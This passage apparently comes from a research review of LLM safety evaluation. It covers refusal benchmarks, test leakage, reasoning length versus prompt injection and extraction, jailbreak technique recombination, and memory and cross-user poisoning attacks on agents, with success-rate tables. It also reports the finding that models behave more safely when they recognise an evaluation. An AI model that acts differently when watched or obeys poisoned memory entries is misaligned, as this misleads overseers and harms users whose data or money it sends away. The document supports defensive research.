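Researchers have responded by using several judges. The *Door-in-the-Face* study counts a reply as a refusal only if two models from different families both classify it as one. This protects against one judge's quirks, though both judges can make the same mistake. RefusalBench uses a panel of three, but the panel for Claude Opus 4.8 was different from the one for earlier models, so part of any difference in their refusal rates may come from the judges.

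### Refusals and prevented harm

Even if a judge identified every refusal correctly, the refusal rate would not show how much harm each refusal prevented. SORRY-Bench has no severity scale. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of such tests, notes this along with the benchmark's fixed data and yes-or-no measure.

StrongREJECT, another test of unsafe requests, grades each reply on how specific and convincing it is:

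S = (1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s are scores from 1 to 5 for how convincing and how specific the reply is. A vague answer with c = 2 and s = 1 gets 0.125, and a detailed one with c = 5 and s = 4 gets 0.875. SORRY-Bench could give both the same mark. The graded score still doesn't measure whether the advice is correct, or whether the user could have found it with a search engine.

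Cui and colleagues call refusal a false binary, because a model can help with part of a request or answer it safely. For example, when *DeflectBench* (2026) tested whether models would write misleading arguments, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 complied at similar rates, 51.6% and 47.6%. But Claude labelled nearly all of its arguments as fallacious and left only 0.3% of its replies unlabelled, compared with 14.4% for GPT-5.5. SORRY-Bench doesn't count warnings, so it would score the two models almost the same. That is fair if the user is a propagandist, who can delete the label, but not if the user is a student who might otherwise believe the argument.

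### Leaked and recognised tests

Developers can lower a score without making a model safer if the test requests end up in the training data. The model then learns to refuse those 440 requests and may respond to similar ones as it did before. Restricting access to SORRY-Bench makes this less likely, but its requests overlap somewhat with older public datasets. Reuse is common among safety datasets. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 published in 2024 took some or all of their material from earlier ones.

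Nobody seems to have measured how much leakage has affected SORRY-Bench. SORRY-Bench's designers can check for it by keeping some items secret, as *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots support people in crisis, does with half of its 718 tasks. A model that did much better on the public half would probably have seen it in training. A fixed test can also become too easy because models improve. Models such as Llama 3 70B now answer nearly all of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, an earlier test.

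Secrecy does not help if a model can tell it is being tested. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) found that models tended to behave more safely when they were more likely to recognise an evaluation. SORRY-Bench's requests are blunt commands with an obvious bad purpose, which real users with bad intentions may avoid. Models could therefore be refusing some of them because they recognise a test. The reworded versions reduce this risk, and so would requests taken from real conversations, but Röttger and colleagues found very few datasets of that kind.

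### Fixed requests and determined attackers

An attacker can also change the conditions under which the model answers, and Xie and colleagues measured the effect of a few such changes on five open models:

| Model | Normal conditions | Safety-focused system prompt | Message markers left out | Reply forced to begin by agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14% | 2% | 44% | 62% |
| Llama 2 70B | 12% | 4% | 28% | 70% |
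| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 9% | 22% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 19% | 33% | 84% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 11% | 26% | 37% |

The order of the models depends on the column. Llama 2 70B has the lowest rate under normal conditions, but Gemma resists a forced opening much better. On these figures, a company might prefer Llama 2 for a hosted chatbot where users cannot write the start of the reply, but would have reason to choose Gemma if it lets customers do so.

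SORRY-Bench leaves out attacks that need gradients or many queries. This limits the conclusions its score can support but makes the test practical to repeat on every new version of a model. Testers who want to know how a model holds up against attackers have to add other tests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) combined standard benchmarks with adversarial and multilingual tests on seven models and found their safety sharply uneven.

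## From chatbots to reasoning models and agents, 2025 onward

SORRY-Bench scores one reply to one request, which suits a chatbot that answers and stops. By 2025, many models wrote out long reasoning before they answered, and developers were building models into agents, programs that let a model browse the web, send email or move money. In papers that year, Prateek Mittal's group at Princeton studied whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack, and what an attacker can do to an agent that keeps a memory or serves several people.

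### Longer reasoning

Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a request, and a reasoning model uses more of it when it writes more working before its answer. In the OpenAI paper *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported that extra reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini more resistant to a variety of attacks. The share of successful attacks fell towards zero in many cases, though with important exceptions. The team had not trained the models against these attacks and only let them reason for longer. If that held generally, a company could make its models more resistant to attack by paying for more computation.

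Tong Wu of Princeton led a study that tested the claim on 12 open models from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families, with 7 to 32 billion weights each. The study, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), had co-authors at NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University and advisers at Google DeepMind. The researchers set the reasoning length at between 100 and 16,000 tokens. When a model reached the limit, their program cut it off and asked for the final answer. When a model stopped early, the program added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

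The team ran three tests. In prompt injection, a document contained an instruction that the model should ignore. In prompt extraction, a user tried to get the model to reveal a secret from its instructions. The third test used SORRY-Bench's harmful requests. The team measured robustness as the share of attempts the model resisted, first in the final answer alone, as if the reasoning were hidden, and then in the reasoning text alone.

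| Test | Final answer, from 100 to 16,000 tokens | Reasoning text, from 100 to 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B rose from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to below 20% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B rose from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B fell by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stayed near 70% | Models fell by 20–40% |

In the first two tests, the prompts told the model explicitly what to ignore or protect, and Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning gave it more chance to notice and apply that rule. Harmful requests are more ambiguous, and more reasoning about them did not produce more refusals, as OpenAI's team had also found. An earlier paper by Wu, Mittal and others showed that inserting guidance into the reasoning of open R1 models made them refuse such requests more often, which suggests that the content of the reasoning matters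 more than its length in these cases.

The last column matters when users can read the reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide it, but open models and xAI's Grok show it. Wu and colleagues explain the decline by noting that every extra token of reasoning is another chance to give the attacker something useful. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 for each token, the chance of at least one such token is about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. The calculation assumes that the risk per token never falls, which may not be true of a model that has already settled on refusing.

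The team points out that how much the decline matters depends on the attack. If a model repeats a planted instruction in its reasoning but then rejects it, an attacker who wants to change the model's answer gains nothing. But a secret key or a set of harmful instructions that appears in the reasoning has leaked, whatever the final answer contains.

Hiding a model's reasoning does not remove the risk, because some models call outside tools while they reason, and a planted instruction can cause an action before there is any answer to check. When Wu and colleagues simulated this with open models, the robustness of Phi-4's reasoning version fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The result is preliminary because the models had no real tools. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden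 reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

The team used simple attacks not designed to exploit long reasoning, so a determined attacker might do better. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), an outside paper, also finds that the benefit is conditional. It reports that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust and adds little when it is not. Its proposed explanation is that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, so a developer could get more from the same computation by first training the model on attacks.

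### Whether new jailbreaks are new

A defence trained on known jailbreaks may fail on new ones, which is an old problem. *Steering Beyond the Support* describes this failure in defences that adjust a model's internal numbers to trigger refusals. These defences depend on a fixed set of example jailbreaks, while real ones keep changing.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu*, from October 2025, proposes that new jailbreaks mostly recombine older techniques. A new jailbreak might combine a fictional setting, a claim of authority and an unusual format, each of which had appeared in earlier attacks. If the proposal is right, a developer could prepare a model for attacks that nobody has written yet by training it on the techniques and their combinations. Mahavir Dabas and Ruoxi Jia of Virginia Tech led the work, and Mittal was a co-author.

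The team tested the hypothesis on 32 papers about attacks, published over two years. An automated process extracted the techniques from the attacks and compressed them into a sparse dictionary, a shorter list of basic techniques that can be combined a few at a time to approximate each original one. A language model then described the entries in words. The team found that a few earlier techniques could account for much of a later attack, and that the match improved as the dictionary covered more of the earlier work.

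The improvement is weak evidence by itself, since a larger dictionary of techniques will usually describe any attack better. The training result is a stronger test. The researchers trained models on many combinations of the basic techniques instead of on individual attacks. This substantially improved resistance to attacks left out of the training, including ones spread over several messages, and the models still refused few harmless requests. Covering more techniques helped more than adding examples of the same ones. But the designers of those unseen attacks were not trying to defeat this training. An attacker who knows about it could look for a technique missing from the dictionary.

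*Steering Beyond the Support*, by contrast, presents a method that simulates the internal state of a jailbroken model without using any knowledge of how jailbreaks work, so it needs no list of techniques.

### When an agent's memory is false

The attacks of 2023 made a model write text it should have refused to write, but an agent can do harm directly, by sending somebody's address to a stranger or paying the wrong account. The person who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually its user, whereas the user of a compromised agent is often the victim. Sceptics can say that a jailbroken chatbot's advice was vague or available elsewhere, but that objection has little force when money has been lost. An attack's success is also easier to measure, since a program can check whether the agent made the payment and nobody has to judge how harmful a text is.

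Agents are open to such attacks partly because a language model keeps nothing between one call and the next. The program around it stores the conversation, the plan and any notes, and supplies them again each time. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, write what the model receives as

c = (p, d, k, h)

where p is the user's request, d is outside material such as web pages, k is fixed knowledge and h is the stored history. Prompt injection tampers with d. A memory attack tampers with h, and the model has no independent record to compare it with. In the terms of the 2024 paper on safety and security, this is an attack on the system's integrity. Chat companies usually keep the history on their own servers, but an agent may keep it on the user's device or with another company, where outsiders may find it easier to reach.

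The group had already shown the danger in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), which studied agents that handle cryptocurrency. According to d'Oleire Uquillas's article for Princeton's AI Lab, *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, Atharv Singh Patlan, Peiyao Sheng and Ashwin Hebbar did the work under Mittal and Pramod Viswanath. False entries in the stored history led an agent built on ElizaOS, an open platform, to send money to the wrong account. Because ElizaOS kept one memory for several services, an entry made through Discord affected a later transfer requested on X. The team documented that transfer on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no market value.

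The later paper, whose four authors were all at Princeton, tested two agents that browse the web. They were Browser-use, which decides one step at a time, and Agent-E, which has a planner that breaks the task into steps and a second component that carries them out. Both ran on GPT-4o. Without defences, prompt injection and tampering with the stored context each made the agents send private data to an outsider in more than 80% of attempts.

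The team then added two standard defences, marking web content as data and adding safety rules to the system prompt. These stopped most prompt injections on Agent-E, but tampering with the stored plan still succeeded on 46% of 45 browsing tasks. Browser-use, which has no planner to check a step against the user's aim, failed on up to 63%.

The false entries worked much better when they seemed to follow from the user's task. In a separate test on Agent-E, entries unrelated to the task never got the agent to leak private data. Entries on the same subject did so in 35.6% of attempts, and entries that also had a plausible link to the attacker's aim did so in 53.3%. Related entries changed the agent's answers to questions of opinion in 94.7% of attempts but got it to state a false fact in only 18.7%, probably because the model had already learned the correct fact.

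Patlan and colleagues gave their attacker write access to the agent's memory, and gaining that access is most of the difficulty in practice. They nevertheless consider the attacker weak because it could not alter the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code. The experiments show what happens once an attacker has this access, but they provide little evidence of how often attackers will gain it.

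They suggest two defences. Developers could train models to notice entries that do not fit the rest of the context, or build memory systems that isolate stored records and guarantee that nobody has altered them. The second aims to make tampering impossible.

### Assistants that several people share

An attacker does not need to break into a shared assistant's memory, because every user can write to it. In a group chat, the agent reads the whole conversation and acts on requests from anyone in it. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MURMUR*, call this attack cross-user poisoning. One person's message sets a rule that sounds like a helpful policy, and the agent later applies it while working for someone else. Sheng was by then at the AI company Sentient, and the other four authors were at Princeton.

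Defences against prompt injection assume that instructions come from the user and that documents contain only data. Some developers also train models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any text the model retrieves. Princeton University lists a 2025 paper on such an instruction hierarchy, led by Wu, among Mittal's publications. Neither approach helps when one user of a shared agent attacks another, because the agent has to obey both users and models learn only to tell users from developers, not one user from another.

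The team confirmed the problem on two existing products, Continua and ElizaOS, using its own accounts on a private server. For a larger test, it built MURMUR, which turns standard single-user agent tests into group conversations. MURMUR has 14 attacks and 111 tasks, set in an airline, an office and a Slack workspace. A language model plays the users. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's chosen actions while serving another user.

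| Model | Cross-user poisoning | The same, with an input filter | Prompt injection, office | Prompt injection, Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.0% | 30.7% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The more capable models did worse against poisoning, perhaps because they remember and carry out a planted rule more reliably. The comparison with prompt injection is somewhat unfair, though. The injections used standard wording public since 2024, so developers had had time to train against it, while the poisoning messages were new. Patlan and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection remains unsolved in general.

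When five groups used the agent at once, the attack affected at least one group in about 59% of Slack sessions, 61% of airline sessions and 86% of office sessions. In most of those sessions it spread to affect at least four of the five, even though the attacker had stopped sending messages.

A model can also confuse users without an attacker. GPT-4.1 completed fewer tasks when it handled more than three or four conversations at once, and the team warns that among friends or colleagues, one person's request may accidentally carry over to others. Developers therefore have reason to separate users even when they trust everyone in the group.

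As a first defence, the team had a small model sort users by task and let the agent see only the messages of the relevant group. The attack's success rate fell to zero in all three settings. Task completion changed little in two of them but fell from 81.3% to 66.7% in Slack, because the sorting sometimes withheld messages the agent needed. The defence works only against attackers outside the victim's group, and the team left attacks aimed at a particular group to later work. An attacker might also create several accounts to get into more groups, and Patlan and colleagues suggest countering this with identity checks and limits on use.

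### What other researchers found in 2026

Other groups have largely confirmed that memory needs its own protection. Dash's *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning, and that agents designed to store and retrieve more are easier to exploit. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) finds more broadly that separating data from instructions misses attacks that manipulate the context and makes agents behave worse in legitimate cases.

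Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) qualify the Princeton results in *Bad Memory*. They tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with models as recent as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It was difficult to get an agent to overwrite its own memory files through outside content. Once harmful text was in those files, it could affect current and later sessions, though success varied a great deal between models and goals. Newer agents therefore seem better at keeping such text out of their memory than at resisting it once it is there.

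*MemSecBench* (2026) compares ways of storing an agent's memory, separately measuring how often an attack succeeds from start to finish and how often the agent can remove the false entries without losing the rest. For the OpenClaw agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, replacing the built-in memory with A-MEM barely changed the success rate of attacks (59.0% to 56.5%) but raised the rate of successful repairs from 46.3% to 87.6%. With GPT-5.5 and a different memory system, attack success fell from 57.1% to 41.0%, while the repair rate hardly changed. No memory system was safer in every combination, so a company has to test the one it uses with its own model and agent.

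Several proposals resemble the isolation that the Princeton team suggested. *AgentKernel* (2026) records the source of every memory and keeps each one private unless someone authorises sharing. It also marks retrieved memories as data that the agent must not treat as instructions, the kind of separation that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider insufficient.

Recording where each memory came from would not resolve every case either. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), which reviews research on memory attacks, describes an attack in which several entries look harmless individually but cause unsafe behaviour together. In another, the stored memory misstates what the user has authorised, so a forbidden action appears to be permitted. Safeguards on the memory reduced the second problem but made the agent less useful.

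Research on shared assistants is at an earlier stage. In *GateMem*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that most memory tests assume a single user, although people in a hospital, workplace or household may share one assistant. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that private information is most likely to leak when several users share one memory store. An agent can also take harmful actions when nobody has tampered with it, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed. Protecting the agent's memory would not prevent such actions.
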